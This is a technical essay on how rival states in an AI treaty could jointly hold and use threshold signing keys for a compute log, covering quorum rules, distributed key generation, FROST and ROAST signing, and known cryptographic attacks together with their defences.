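Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on such rules in the 1980s with arms control in mind. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons 1990) gives the example of a treaty that allows an action only if two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team agree. Extra members of one team cannot make up for missing members of the other. Simmons's later paper, *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, adds that each nation can set the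 internal rules for its own team, so long as neither nation can substitute for the other.

The same idea works with states in place of team members. If two rival blocs, A and B, have three states each, the rule can require two signatures from each bloc. A plain four-of-six rule also requires four signatures, but it would accept a checkpoint signed by all three states in one bloc and only one in the other.

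| | Any four of six | Two from each bloc of three |
|---|---|---|
| Who can forge | Any four states | Two states from A together with two from B |
| Who can block | Any three states | Any two states in the same bloc |
| Who can cause a conflict | Any two dishonest states | One dishonest state in A together with one in B |
| Chance of a quorum at 90% availability | 98.4% | 94.5% |

Under the plain rule, all three states in bloc A could forge a checkpoint with the help of one state from bloc B. Under the bloc rule they would need two, because a group of four states with three members from one bloc does not count as a quorum. This rule excludes six of the 15 possible groups of four.

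Conflicting checkpoints require dishonest states in both blocs because any two quorums overlap within each bloc. Each quorum includes two of A's three states, so at least one state in A must have signed both versions. The same is true of B. If every state in B is honest, no conflict is possible, even if all three states in A are dishonest. Under the plain rule, two dishonest states in A could create a conflict by signing one version with A's third state and one state from B, and the other version with B's remaining two states.

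The disadvantage of a bloc rule is that two states in one bloc can stop the log, whereas under the plain rule it takes three. A bloc rule therefore suits rivals who fear a false record more than an interrupted one.

The ten-state group could combine both rules. If it consists of two blocs of three states each and four unaligned states, a plain seven-of-ten rule would let seven states sign without any member of one bloc. The treaty could still require seven signatures, including at least two from each bloc. Producing a conflict would then take at least four dishonest states, including at least one from each bloc. However, two members of the same bloc could block signing. This combination is an inference from Simmons's examples and ordinary quorum arithmetic, not a published AI treaty proposal.

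With separate signatures, a bloc rule takes only a few more lines in the verifier's policy. A message on Sigsum's mailing list, *Policies and web-friendly format*, sketches a policy with nested groups that requires two of three witnesses from group X and any one of three from group Y. Such rules are easy to get wrong. The example also accepts a signature from witness Z1 as an alternative, so Z1 alone can satisfy a policy that otherwise requires three witnesses.

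With a shared key, each bloc can control one half of a joint signature and divide its half among its members. The scheme by Gerhart and colleagues divides one half in this way, and the party holding the other half doesn't need to change anything. But the scheme's smallest useful group has four members, three of whom must sign, so a bloc of three states would need a different scheme or a fourth member.

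### Weighted votes

Some states might instead demand more votes than others. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates weighted control with a company vault that opens when the codes entered total at least five points. The owner's code is worth five points, each of three managers' codes is worth three, and each of three shift leaders' codes is worth one. The owner can open the vault alone, but a manager needs either another manager or two shift leaders.

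The same conditions apply if the drafters count votes instead of states. Suppose two large states have three votes each and the other eight have one each, for a total of 14, and a checkpoint needs ten. Any two quorums then overlap by at least six votes, which is how many the two large states hold together. If both double-sign, each version needs only four more votes, and the eight small states can supply them without knowing about the other version. Two dishonest states are therefore enough to cause a conflict, compared with four when every state has one vote.

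Weights are also a clumsy way to give particular states a veto. Raising the threshold to 12 would let either large state block a checkpoint alone, but it would also let any three small states block one together.

The simplest way to weight votes with a shared key is to give heavier voters more shares. Simmons objects that the members with the most authority then have the most secret material to protect. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) also considers letting very small parties pool their weight and splitting a large party into several virtual ones. A party with 33% of the weight, for example, would become three virtual parties with 11% each. The virtual parties are still one government, and a single break-in might expose all their shares.

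*Swiper* (2023) describes a way to enforce exact weights with a key whose shares only approximate them. The members first vote without revealing anything secret, and honest members contribute to the signature only once the votes pass the required weight. This adds one round of messages and depends on honest members waiting for the vote.

### Vetoes and supermajorities

A treaty could give a state a veto directly by naming it as a required signer. Aarne and Petrie, writing about who should approve updates to the rules on flexHEG chips, expect major states to demand this. In their basic design, a small set of approvers must all sign an update. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states could act together as one approver.

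Aarne and Petrie argue that other states could collude against a state that lacks the votes to block an update. They could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state, or threaten such a rule to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed for protection at n − k, where k is the threshold, but the exact number is n − k + 1. If the threshold is seven out of ten votes, a state with three votes cannot stop the other seven from passing an update. Dividing a state's votes among independent representatives would not help much, since Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their representatives vote together.

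Aarne and Petrie also make a case for supermajorities. If every approver must agree, the approver most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules can be, and each additional approver slows decisions. A supermajority can also restrain a single state that is gathering too much power. They think states might accept this if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be restrained. That condition may be hard to meet in AI, where governments already have a good idea of who is ahead.

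The published draft closest to the ten-state example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses vetoes. It proposes an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The council's proactive decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Urgent changes, such as a lower limit on the computation used in training, could take effect at once but would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The draft covers decisions about the agreement and does not specify who should sign a log.

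Unlike a set of rules, a checkpoint doesn't restrict anyone's chips, but seven states could still sign a false record that incriminates an eighth. A veto would protect the eighth state from that. A state with a veto and a secure key would also know of every valid checkpoint, because each one needs its signature, so it could be sure there is no second version. No threshold short of unanimity can provide that certainty. Under a plain seven-of-ten rule, the state has to trust that no more than three of the others are dishonest.

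Requiring particular states to sign is a serious drawback for a log that needs a new signature every hour. If seven of the ten states must sign, including two named states, the chance of reaching a quorum falls to 80.6%. Either named state could also stop the log for everyone and demand concessions to restart it. A veto over new rules does less damage if the old rules stay in force while negotiations continue.

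Aarne and Petrie's basic design uses this difference. All approvers must sign a new rule, but a smaller fraction, such as a majority, can extend the current one so that the chips don't shut down. They warn against letting one or two approvers grant extensions, because a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Requiring a larger fraction makes this harder but gives more power to approvers who refuse to sign.

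A treaty could apply the same distinction to the certificates for its working keys. Seven of ten states could renew an unchanged list of keys, while a new list would also need the signature of each major state, so any major state could block a change of membership. If the states used a shared ceremony key, they would need two, one for renewals and one for changes. Checkpoints would need seven signatures and give no state a veto, so a major state could not interrupt the record by itself. This arrangement applies Aarne and Petrie's idea for chip rules to log keys, and no published AI treaty proposal contains it.

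## Generating a shared key that no party sees whole

Suppose the ten states choose a shared ceremony key with a threshold of seven. If one machine generated the key and then split it, whoever controlled that machine could keep a copy. In distributed key generation (DKG), the states create the shares and the public key together. The private key never exists in one place, although any seven states could compute it from their shares.

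### Shares as points on a polynomial

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to hide a number in a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. For a threshold of t, the secret s becomes the constant term of

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

and the other coefficients are random. Party 1 receives the share f(1), party 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any t parties can work out the polynomial from their shares and calculate f(0), which is the secret.

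The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 11, for example, 12 becomes 1 and −2 becomes 9. With a threshold of 2, a secret of 9 and the line f(x) = 9 + 3x, the shares of parties 1, 2 and 3 are f(1) = 1, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 7. Parties 1 and 2 recover the secret by calculating 2f(1) − f(2), which is 2 − 4 = −2, or 9 modulo 11.

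On its own, Party 1 knows only that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. For each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one line fits, so the share rules out none of them. In the same way, six of the ten states' shares would fit every possible key equally well, so no amount of computing power could narrow down the key from those shares alone.

Shamir's method needs a trusted dealer, who chooses the polynomial and therefore knows the secret. *The Key to FROST*, by Nick, Bickers and Ruffing, calls the dealer a single point of failure. In a treaty, the dealer would hold the whole key, if only for a few minutes, which is what the states wanted to avoid. A dishonest or careless dealer could also give one state a wrong share, and that state might not find out until it tried to sign. Using a dealer is simpler, though, because the states don't have to run a protocol with one another. States that already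 trust one device to hold a guarded key might reasonably trust it to deal shares too.

### Every party becomes a dealer

Pedersen's *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (1991) removed the trusted dealer by having every party deal shares of its own random number. The private key is the sum of these numbers, which nobody calculates.

The parties need to check one another's shares without seeing the polynomials. They use a number g whose powers are easy to calculate modulo a large prime, although nobody can feasibly work backwards from gᵃ to a. A party can therefore publish gᵃ as a commitment to a, which fixes a without revealing it. Paul Feldman devised this way of checking shares, and cryptographers call the published values Feldman commitments.

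The protocol has six steps:

1. Party i chooses a random polynomial fᵢ(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹.
2. It publishes one commitment for each coefficient: A₀ = g^a₀, A₁ = g^a₁, and so on up to Aₜ₋₁.
3. It privately sends the value fᵢ(j) to each other party j, and keeps fᵢ(i).
4. Party j checks that g^fᵢ(j) equals A₀ × A₁^j × A₂^(j²) × … × Aₜ₋₁^(jᵗ⁻¹). If the two differ, it complains.
5. If every check passes, party j adds up the values it holds. Its share is sⱼ = f₁(j) + f₂(j) + … + fₙ(j).
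6. Everyone multiplies together the first commitment, A₀, of each party. The product is the public key.

Three parties with a threshold of 2 can follow these steps with small numbers. They calculate the shares modulo 11 and use powers of 2 modulo 23 for the commitments. These powers repeat every 11 steps, so arithmetic in the exponent is also modulo 11.

| Dealer | Polynomial | Commitments | Value for party 1 | Value for party 2 | Value for party 3 |
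|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 3 + 2x | 8, 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Party 2 | 5 + 4x | 9, 16 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Party 3 | 1 + 8x | 2, 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Combined | 9 + 3x | 6, 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Party 2 receives the value 7 from party 1. It calculates 2⁷, which is 13 modulo 23, and compares it with 8 × 4² from party 1's commitments, which is also 13. Once all the checks have passed, each party adds up its own column, and the resulting shares are 1, 4 and 7. The private key is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, but each party knows only one of those three numbers. The public key is 8 × 9 × 2, which is 6 modulo 23, the same as 2⁹.

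With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key by trial and error. For Ed25519, the prime for the shares has 76 digits. Communication remains modest. Ten states with a threshold of seven would publish 70 commitments and send 90 private values.

### How one state could gain a hidden veto

These checks don't limit the degree of a party's polynomial. Suppose party 3 secretly adds 2x², making its polynomial 1 + 8x + 2x². It sends 0 to party 1 and 3 to party 2, keeps 10 for itself, and publishes a third commitment, 2² = 4. The checks still pass. Party 2, for instance, calculates 2³ = 8 from the value it received and 2 × 3² × 4⁴ from the commitments, which is also 8 modulo 23.

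The combined polynomial is now 9 + 3x + 2x², and the shares become 3, 1 and 3. The private key is still 9 and the public key is still 6, so nothing looks wrong. But it now takes all three shares to recover 9. Parties 1 and 2 recover 5, parties 1 and 3 recover 3, and parties 2 and 3 recover 8.

In 2024, Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* disclosed a flaw that lets one participant raise the threshold unnoticed. The security firm had been reviewing the code of a client, Chainflip, which was protected because it checked the number of commitments. The firm then found the flaw in ten other implementations. Seven were based on FROST, a widely used protocol for threshold signatures: its reference implementation, Frost-Dalek, FROST-BIP340, and the versions by the Zcash Foundation, Penumbra, Toposware and Trust Machines. The other three, by ZenGo-X, Safeheron and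 LatticeX, used the older GG18 or GG20 protocols. Of the ten maintainers the firm contacted in January 2024, seven replied at first, and four of those had fixed the problem or planned to.

Trail of Bits treats the flaw as a way to make a key unusable, but a state that exploited it could also correct the result, because it knows its own extra term. When parties 1 and 2 recover 5, party 3 knows that its term has added 7 and that subtracting 7 gives the right answer. The same kind of correction works on a signature, so the state could correct the signatures it approved of and let the others fail.

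Each honest state uses a polynomial of degree 6. If one of the ten states added a term in x⁹, signing would require all ten shares. A trial signature by all ten delegates would succeed, and the problem would appear only when seven states tried to sign without the cheating state. If the term were in x¹⁰, even ten shares would be too few, and nobody could sign unless the cheating state supplied a correction. Trail of Bits adds that some software might wrongly identify an honest participant as the cause of the failed signature.

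The remedy is to count each party's commitments. A polynomial of degree t − 1 has t coefficients, so party 3 should have published two commitments, and each of the ten states should publish seven. A party can't evade this count by leaving out the commitment to its extra term. If party 3 published only its first two commitments, party 2 would calculate 8 on one side and 18 on the other, and would complain.

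Chainflip's code also guarded against a threshold that is too low. If party 3 had chosen 1 + 5x, the x terms would have added up to 11x, which is zero modulo 11, and every share would have been the private key itself. The chance of this is one in 11 in the example and negligible with a real key, but checking that the commitments to the highest-degree coefficients don't multiply to 1 takes almost no computation.

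### What the last party to act can do

In a rogue-key attack, a party waits for the others' commitments and then tries to choose the key. Suppose party 3 sees the others' first commitments, 8 and 9, and wants the group's private key to be 4, for which the public key is 2⁴ = 16. It publishes 13 as its own first commitment, because 8 × 9 × 13 is 16 modulo 23.

With numbers of realistic size, party 3 would not know the exponent behind its own commitment, which makes it hard to send values that pass the checks. But the checks only work if enough honest parties make them. Baird's *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* shows how colluders can defeat them when the threshold is more than about half the group. Baird's formula, n − t + 2, gives five colluders for a seven-of-ten key, but four states are enough to obtain the key. Only six honest states then check the values, and a polynomial with seven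 coefficients can match any six values and still leave its constant term free.

Pedersen's original paper assumes that n is at least 2t − 1, which would limit a group of ten to a threshold of five. Komlo and Goldberg's *FROST* adds a safeguard for thresholds of half the group or more, which a seven-of-ten key needs. Each party must prove that it knows the number a₀ behind its first commitment, A₀. It picks a random number k and calculates R = gᵏ. It then hashes R together with A₀, its own number in the group and a text identifying this run of the protocol to get a number c, and publishes R and μ = k + a₀c. The others check that g^μ equals R × A₀^c. A party that doesn't know a₀ cannot feasibly produce a μ that passes, and the identifying text stops it from copying a proof made in an earlier ceremony.

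As another safeguard, all parties can publish hashes of their commitments before anyone reveals the commitments. Baird recommends this for the whole polynomial, and Pedersen's 1991 protocol already included it for the first commitment.

Even a party that knows its own number can influence the result by dropping out. Suppose two colluding states want the public key to be an even number. Once all the commitments are public, they calculate the key with and without one colluder's contribution. If only the key without it is even, the other colluder files a complaint against that state, which doesn't answer, and the group excludes it. The colluders can choose between two keys, so the chance of an even key rises from one half to three quarters. In the three-party example, the public key is 6 with party 3's contribution and 3 without it.

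Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, proved that a few dishonest parties can bias Pedersen's protocol in this way, and designed a version that prevents this. They also proved that the original is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, the type FROST produces. But Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Chainlink DKG*, note that the same bias makes threshold signatures insecure with ECDSA, another common algorithm. They therefore prefer a protocol that produces an unbiased key, so that nobody has to repeat the analysis for each new use. The states should use such a protocol if they haven't settled on Schnorr signatures.

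### Making sure everyone sees the same messages

Party 3 could also send different commitments to different parties. Suppose it deals honestly to party 1, using 1 + 8x, but uses 2 + 8x for party 2. Both sets of values pass their checks. Party 1 then calculates a public key of 6 and party 2 calculates 12, and their shares belong to different polynomials.

All the proofs above assume a broadcast channel, which gives every party the same public messages. Komlo and Goldberg suggest either a central server that all parties trust to show them the same commitments, or an extra round in which the parties compare what they received. Ten rival states would probably prefer the comparison. Each state could hash the full list of commitments and sign the hash, and the others could check that all ten hashes match.

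The parties must also agree on whether the protocol succeeded. If five states believe it failed and delete their shares, the other five are left with a key they cannot use. Nick and colleagues regard agreement as the main difficulty of DKG in practice. They note that the technical standard for FROST leaves key generation out of scope, and that several implementations leave agreement to the programmers who use them. Their own protocol, ChillDKG, has agreement built in. Even specialists can get this step wrong. The changelog in the Bitcoin Development Mailing List's *BIP Draft* (2024) records a fix for a vulnerability in ChillDKG where the signature confirming agreement did not cover the entire message.

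Breidenbach and colleagues instead run their protocol over a separate consensus system, which puts all messages in a single order. If the dealers run that system themselves, ten states can again tolerate at most three dishonest ones. Their design also separates the dealers from the recipients of shares. Recipients don't have to send any messages, so a device that will hold a share can stay offline throughout, which would suit states that want to keep their HSMs off any network.

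### Excluding a party or starting again

When party 2 complains about a value from party 1, the others cannot tell at first who is at fault. Pedersen has each sender sign the values it sends, so party 2 can publish the value with party 1's signature. If party 2 received 8 instead of 7, anyone can calculate that 2⁸ is 3 modulo 23, while the commitments give 13. The signature proves that party 1 sent the wrong value. If party 2 claims it received nothing, however, it has no signature to publish.

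Pedersen's protocol and FROST's both stop after an error. Komlo and Goldberg expect FROST's participants to investigate the cause before they try again, so that a dishonest participant cannot keep forcing restarts until they get a key they want. A robust protocol instead excludes the faulty party and continues with the others.

drand, a service that publishes random numbers, excludes faulty parties. According to drand's *Concepts*, its key generation has up to three phases. Each computer, or node, first sends out its commitments and encrypted values. Each then reports which values were valid, treating a missing one as invalid. If there are complaints, the accused nodes publish the disputed values unencrypted so that everyone can check them. A time limit ends each phase, which prevents one silent node from holding up the rest. drand's software also rejects any node whose number of commitments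 differs from the threshold, so it blocks the threshold-raising attack.

Excluding a state lets the ceremony continue, but it would change the balance of power in the treaty. If nine states held shares and seven still had to sign, three refusals would block a signature instead of four. The excluded state would also lose its share of the key, perhaps because of a faulty cable. Restarting is the better default for a ceremony key, since the states create one so rarely that a delay of days is acceptable. The treaty should require them to identify the cause before restarting, and should specify what happens if the same state causes a second failure.

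### The experience of drand

drand shows how DKG works among organizations that do not share an employer. EPFL (2019), the Swiss university where the software originated, reported that it had founded the League of Entropy to run the service with Cloudflare, Protocol Labs, Kudelski Security and the University of Chile. The main network became a production service in August 2020, as drand (2020) announced, and drand now describes the League as a coalition of 15 independent organizations. They hold shares of a common key and use it to sign a message at regular intervals. Anyone can hash the signature to get a random number. More than half of the nodes must take part in each signature.

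Its best-documented problems occurred on a test network. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, reports that 12 nodes took part in a key ceremony in May 2023 with a threshold of seven. Software faults prevented two from completing it, leaving ten working shares. A third node dropped out because its operator did not upgrade the software. A new employee at a fourth organization accidentally overwrote its key pair, which left eight working nodes, one more than the threshold.

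On February 21, 2024, the members were preparing another ceremony when an upgrade disrupted the connections between nodes. The network fell below its threshold, and signing stopped for about 45 minutes. The ceremony then ran into more bugs. It was past midnight for the members in Asia, and the organizers called off the ceremony for the second time in a row. They planned to let members join future ceremonies at any time within a week.

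A more dangerous flaw reached the production software. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, explains that version 2, released in June 2024, accepted an operator's commands through the same network port as messages from other nodes. One rogue operator could have issued commands as the other operators, accepted new group terms on their behalf, and repeatedly removed members and lowered the threshold until the rogue operator's own nodes could recover the whole private key. A member of the League reported the flaw on February 18, 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg says that nobody exploited it on any major network, since many people would have noticed an attack.

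Specialists had audited the cryptographic changes in version 2, but the flaw was in the surrounding code, which was part of a 70,000-line review. A treaty's auditors would therefore need to examine how a device receives commands as well as how it calculates shares. Changes to the member list or threshold should require approval at each state's own device. drand's record mostly concerns accidents among organizations that wanted the service to succeed, so it offers little evidence about how DKG would perform if a participant with a government's resources wanted it to fail.

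### Tests before accepting a key

The following tests are based on the safeguards in these protocols and the ways the protocols have failed. Applying them to a treaty log key is an inference, and no published AI treaty proposal contains such a list. The states should complete every test before anyone certifies the public key or installs it on a verifier.

1. Each state confirms that the member list and threshold match the treaty. Trail of Bits and Baird use t for the degree of the polynomial, so in software that follows their convention, a setting of 7 would require eight signers.
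2. Each state has a different number from 1 to 10. No state may have the number 0, or any number equal to 0 modulo the prime, because its share would then be the private key.
3. Each state has published exactly seven commitments, and the ten highest ones don't multiply to 1.
4. All ten proofs of knowledge are valid and refer to this ceremony.
5. Each state has checked the nine values it received against the senders' commitments.
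6. All ten states have signed the same hash of the public messages, including the member list, the threshold and every commitment.
7. Each state has calculated the public key on its own equipment, and the results match.
8. Groups of exactly seven states have produced valid trial signatures, with each state taking part at least once and sitting out at least once.

The trial signatures reveal faults that the other tests can miss, such as a device that failed to save its share. Four groups are enough, for example one without states 1–3, one without 4–6, one without 7–9 and one without 8–10. If one state had secretly raised the threshold, at least one group would leave that state out, and its trial would fail. The states should sign a text that no verifier could mistake for a certificate or a checkpoint.

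FROST requires each party to delete its polynomial and the values it received once it has calculated its share. No test can confirm that the states have done this, though witnesses at a physical ceremony can at least watch the equipment. Finally, as in Pedersen's protocol, every state signs the new public key with its own existing key. If a state refuses, it should have to name the test that failed, and the others can repeat that test from the published record or with a new trial signature.

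## Signing a checkpoint jointly

Suppose the ten states have generated a shared key, and a data center's log has grown from six entries to eight since they last signed. The log's operator proposes a new checkpoint. Seven states must decide whether to accept it and, if they do, produce one signature without assembling the key.

### What each state checks by itself

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, is an informational document, not a formal internet standard. It recommends that signers validate every message, so that nobody can use them to obtain signatures on arbitrary text, but leaves the details to each application. For a treaty log, the practice of public log witnesses suggests four checks that each state's signing device, or signer, should make on its own. No published AI treaty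 proposal specifies these checks.

1. **The log's identity.** The checkpoint must name the log that the signer expects. One key might serve many data centers, and without a name, a genuine checkpoint from one could pass for another's.
2. **The last checkpoint.** The signer looks up the last checkpoint it signed for this log, which here has six entries. The new one can't be smaller. If it is the same size, it must have the same root.
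3. **The consistency proof.** The proof must connect the checkpoint on record to the proposed one.
4. **Earlier attempts.** The signer confirms that it has never approved a conflicting checkpoint, even in a session that failed. It then saves the new size and root before it releases anything calculated from its share.

Failed sessions matter because somebody may have kept the signer's contribution and could still complete the signature. The signer records the checkpoint before sending its contribution because, if it sent the contribution first and then lost power, it could restart with no memory of the checkpoint and approve a different eight-entry history.

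Each state can sign as soon as it has made these checks if the signatures are separate, but with a shared key the states still have to run a protocol such as FROST to sign. They would use the same protocol to sign a certificate with a ceremony key, but would check names and dates instead of a consistency proof.

### How FROST produces a signature

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which work like the proofs of knowledge from key generation but include a message m in the hash. A signer with private key s and public key Y = gˢ picks a random number k, called a nonce, and calculates R = gᵏ. The hash of R, Y and m is the challenge c, and the signature is R together with z = k + cs. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that gᶻ = R × Yᶜ. In FROST, seven states jointly calculate R and z without any state knowing s or k.

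A coordinator passes the messages between them. It can be one of the states or an outsider, such as the log's operator.

1. Each signer i picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ. It sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ.
2. The coordinator sends all seven signers the checkpoint m and a list B of the signers' numbers and commitments.
3. Each signer confirms that its own commitments are on the list. For every signer on the list, it hashes Y, m, B and that signer's number to get a binding factor, ρᵢ.
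4. It calculates Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ for each of the seven signers and multiplies the results to get R. It then hashes R, Y and m to get the challenge c.
5. It calculates its partial signature, zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc, where sᵢ is its share of the key. It sends zᵢ to the coordinator and deletes its nonces.
6. The coordinator adds the seven partial signatures to get z, and checks the signature R, z before publishing it.

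The number λᵢ is the weight that share i carries in recovering the key. It depends only on which parties sign:

λᵢ = the product of j / (j − i) over every other signer j

For parties 1 and 2 the weights are 2 and −1, because the secret is 2f(1) − f(2).

In the three-party example, the shares were 1, 4 and 7, the private key was 9 and the public key was 6. Suppose parties 1 and 2 sign a checkpoint and the challenge is 5. Real binding factors and challenges are hashes, but this example uses small made-up numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. As before, commitments are powers of 2 modulo 23, and everything else is modulo 11.

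| | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the key | 1 | 4 |
| Secret nonces d and e | 1 and 4 | 2 and 5 |
| Commitments D and E | 2 and 16 | 4 and 9 |
| Binding factor ρ | 6 | 3 |
| Combined nonce d + ρe | 3 | 6 |
| Combined commitment D × E^ρ | 8 | 18 |
| Weight λ | 2 | −1 |
| Partial signature z | 3 + 2 × 1 × 5 = 2 | 6 − 4 × 5 = 8 |

The partial signatures add up to 10. Someone who knew the private key could confirm this: the combined nonces add up to 9, which happens to equal the private key, and 9 + 9 × 5 = 54, or 10 modulo 11. A verifier knows only the public key, 6, and the signature, in which R is 8 × 18, or 6 modulo 23, and z is 10. The verifier calculates that 2¹⁰ and 6 × 6⁵ both equal 12 modulo 23, and accepts the signature.

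FROST uses two nonces and a binding factor to prevent a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. A dishonest party could open many sessions at once, choose its commitments after seeing everyone else's, and combine partial signatures from those sessions into a signature on a message that no honest party had approved. Komlo and Goldberg prevent this by making each binding factor depend on the message and on every commitment in the list, so partial signatures from different sessions can't be combined this way.

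### Why a signer can use a nonce only once

Suppose party 1 uses its combined nonce of 3 again, for a checkpoint with a challenge of 7. Its partial signature is 3 + 2 × 1 × 7 = 17, or 6 modulo 11. Anyone who has both partial signatures can subtract the first from the second, which gives 6 − 2 = 4. The nonce cancels out, so this difference equals 2 × (7 − 5) = 4 times the share, and the share is 1. *Dangers Of Determinism In Threshold Signatures* gives the same algebra for ordinary Schnorr signatures, where two signatures made with the same nonce reveal the whole private key.

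In FROST the binding factor changes from session to session, so a signer that reuses d and e still gets a new combined nonce. An attacker therefore needs three partial signatures to solve for the three unknowns, d, e and the signer's share. Connolly and colleagues forbid reusing d and e even once.

A state could repeat nonces by accident if it restored its signer from an old backup. The risk is greater if the signer generates nonces in advance and stores them. Komlo and Goldberg's original design lets signers publish a batch of commitments ahead of time, which saves one exchange of messages when they sign. A log that signs hourly doesn't need to save that exchange, so its signers can create new nonces for each session.

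A single Ed25519 signer avoids repeating nonces by calculating each one from the message and the private key. This method is dangerous in a group because a dishonest signer could request a second signature on the same checkpoint and change only its own commitment. The honest signers would then use the same nonces with a different challenge. FROST signers instead make each nonce by hashing 32 new random bytes with their key share, which also gives some protection if the random number generator is weak. The randomness creates a risk for rival states, since a signer could choose its nonces to hide a message in the signature.

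### The coordinator's limited power

The coordinator never receives a secret. According to Komlo and Goldberg, a malicious coordinator can't learn the private key or obtain a signature on a message the signers didn't approve. If it sends different checkpoints or lists to different signers, their partial signatures add up to an invalid signature.

The coordinator can selectively exclude states, drop messages, withhold a finished signature or falsely accuse a signer. The states can avoid depending on it by sending their commitments and partial signatures directly to one another. Seven signers would then send 42 messages in each of the two rounds, which is no burden. Every signer could add up the partial signatures and publish the result, and the three states that did not sign could copy the new checkpoint into their records.

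If the final signature is invalid, anyone with the session's messages can find out who caused it. Each party has a public key share, Yᵢ = g^sᵢ, which the others can calculate from the commitments published during key generation. A correct partial signature satisfies

g^zᵢ = Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ × Yᵢ^(λᵢc)

Suppose party 2 sends 9 instead of 8. The total becomes 11, which is 0 modulo 11, and the signature fails because 2⁰ is 1, not 12. For party 2, the right-hand side of the equation is 3 modulo 23, which matches 2⁸ but not 2⁹, which is 6, so party 2 is at fault. If all states also sign their messages with their own keys, the coordinator can't invent a bad value and blame it on one of them. Connolly and colleagues suggest testing the complete signature first and the partial ones only if it fails, which takes less computation when everyone is honest.

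### Getting a signature despite stalling

A party that sends nothing is harder to deal with, because its connection may just be slow. FROST produces a signature only if every signer on the list finishes. The others can't replace a silent state halfway through, because the weights and binding factors depend on who is on the list. They have to start again with a different set of seven signers.

If three of ten states secretly intend to stall, only one of the 120 possible groups of seven will succeed. The coordinator could set a deadline and exclude any state that missed it. A short deadline would exclude honest states with poor connections, while a long one would let each stalling state delay the checkpoint by the length of the deadline.

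*ROAST* (Ruffing, Ronge and colleagues, 2022) avoids deadlines by running several FROST sessions at once. The coordinator keeps a list of available signers. Whenever the list has seven names, the coordinator starts a session with those seven and takes them off the list. A signer gets back on the list by returning a valid partial signature along with new commitments for its next session. The coordinator ignores any signer that sends an invalid partial signature.

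A state that stalls stays off the list, so it can hold up only one session, and three such states can hold up at most three. The seven honest states always return to the list eventually, and by the fourth session at the latest, all seven signers are honest. In general, ROAST needs at most n − t + 1 sessions. In a blog post about the protocol, Ruffing, Jin and Nick give the example of a council in which seven of 13 members must sign a bill. A secretary who prepared a copy for every possible group of seven would need 1,716 copies, but with ROAST's method seven are enough.

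Signers that stall cause the most delay if they cooperate at first. *ROAST in Rust* (Schacher, 2024) tested an implementation against attackers that each behaved honestly for a different number of rounds before they stopped responding, so that each could spoil a separate session. Signers that never responded would not have delayed anything, because the coordinator would never have put them in a session.

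ROAST works only if at least seven states are honest and their messages eventually arrive. If four states refuse to sign, no protocol can produce a signature. The coordinator must also keep running, but the states can replace it if it stops, and it can't forge anything. The underlying scheme must stay secure when sessions run at the same time and must reveal who sent a bad value. FROST does both. Several sessions may finish and produce different valid signatures, which is harmless for a log because they are all for the same checkpoint.

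### Attackers who choose their targets late

Most security proofs for threshold signatures assume that the attacker decides which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. An intelligence service could instead watch the signing and then decide whom to hack. Cryptographers call this an adaptive attacker.

At Crypto 2025, Crites and Stewart (2025) showed in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* how such an attacker might forge a signature with too few shares. In the three-party example, the public key shares are 2, 16 and 13. An attacker who holds no shares uses party 3's public key share, 13, as the R of a forged signature and hashes it with a false checkpoint. Suppose the challenge is 2. The attacker needs z = s₃ + 2s, where s₃ is party 3's share and s is the private key. Because the shares lie on a straight line that starts at s, this sum always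 equals 3s₁. The attacker therefore breaks into party 1, obtains its share, which is 1, and publishes z = 3. The forgery passes because 2³ and 13 × 6² both equal 8 modulo 23.

The attacker used one share, although the threshold is two. Three of the 11 possible challenges would have worked, each with a different victim. An attacker who had to choose the victim in advance could have used only one of the three.

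The attack applies to a scheme if it meets three conditions:

- The public key shares are public.
- The secret shares lie on a polynomial.
- The result verifies as an ordinary Schnorr signature.

FROST and ROAST meet all three. But with a real key, the attacker would have to find a set of parties whose shares fit the challenge, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, January 2026) reported that this search is equivalent to a well-studied problem in coding theory. Researchers have proved that problem hard in general, but the proofs don't quite cover the numbers used in Schnorr signatures.

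For ten states, such a set almost certainly doesn't exist. An attacker who could corrupt six states would have 210 sets to choose from, and each set fits only one challenge in about 2²⁵². Even 2¹⁰⁰ attempts would have a negligible chance of success. The attack matters for groups of hundreds, which have so many possible sets that one might fit any given challenge. This count doesn't rule out other attacks.

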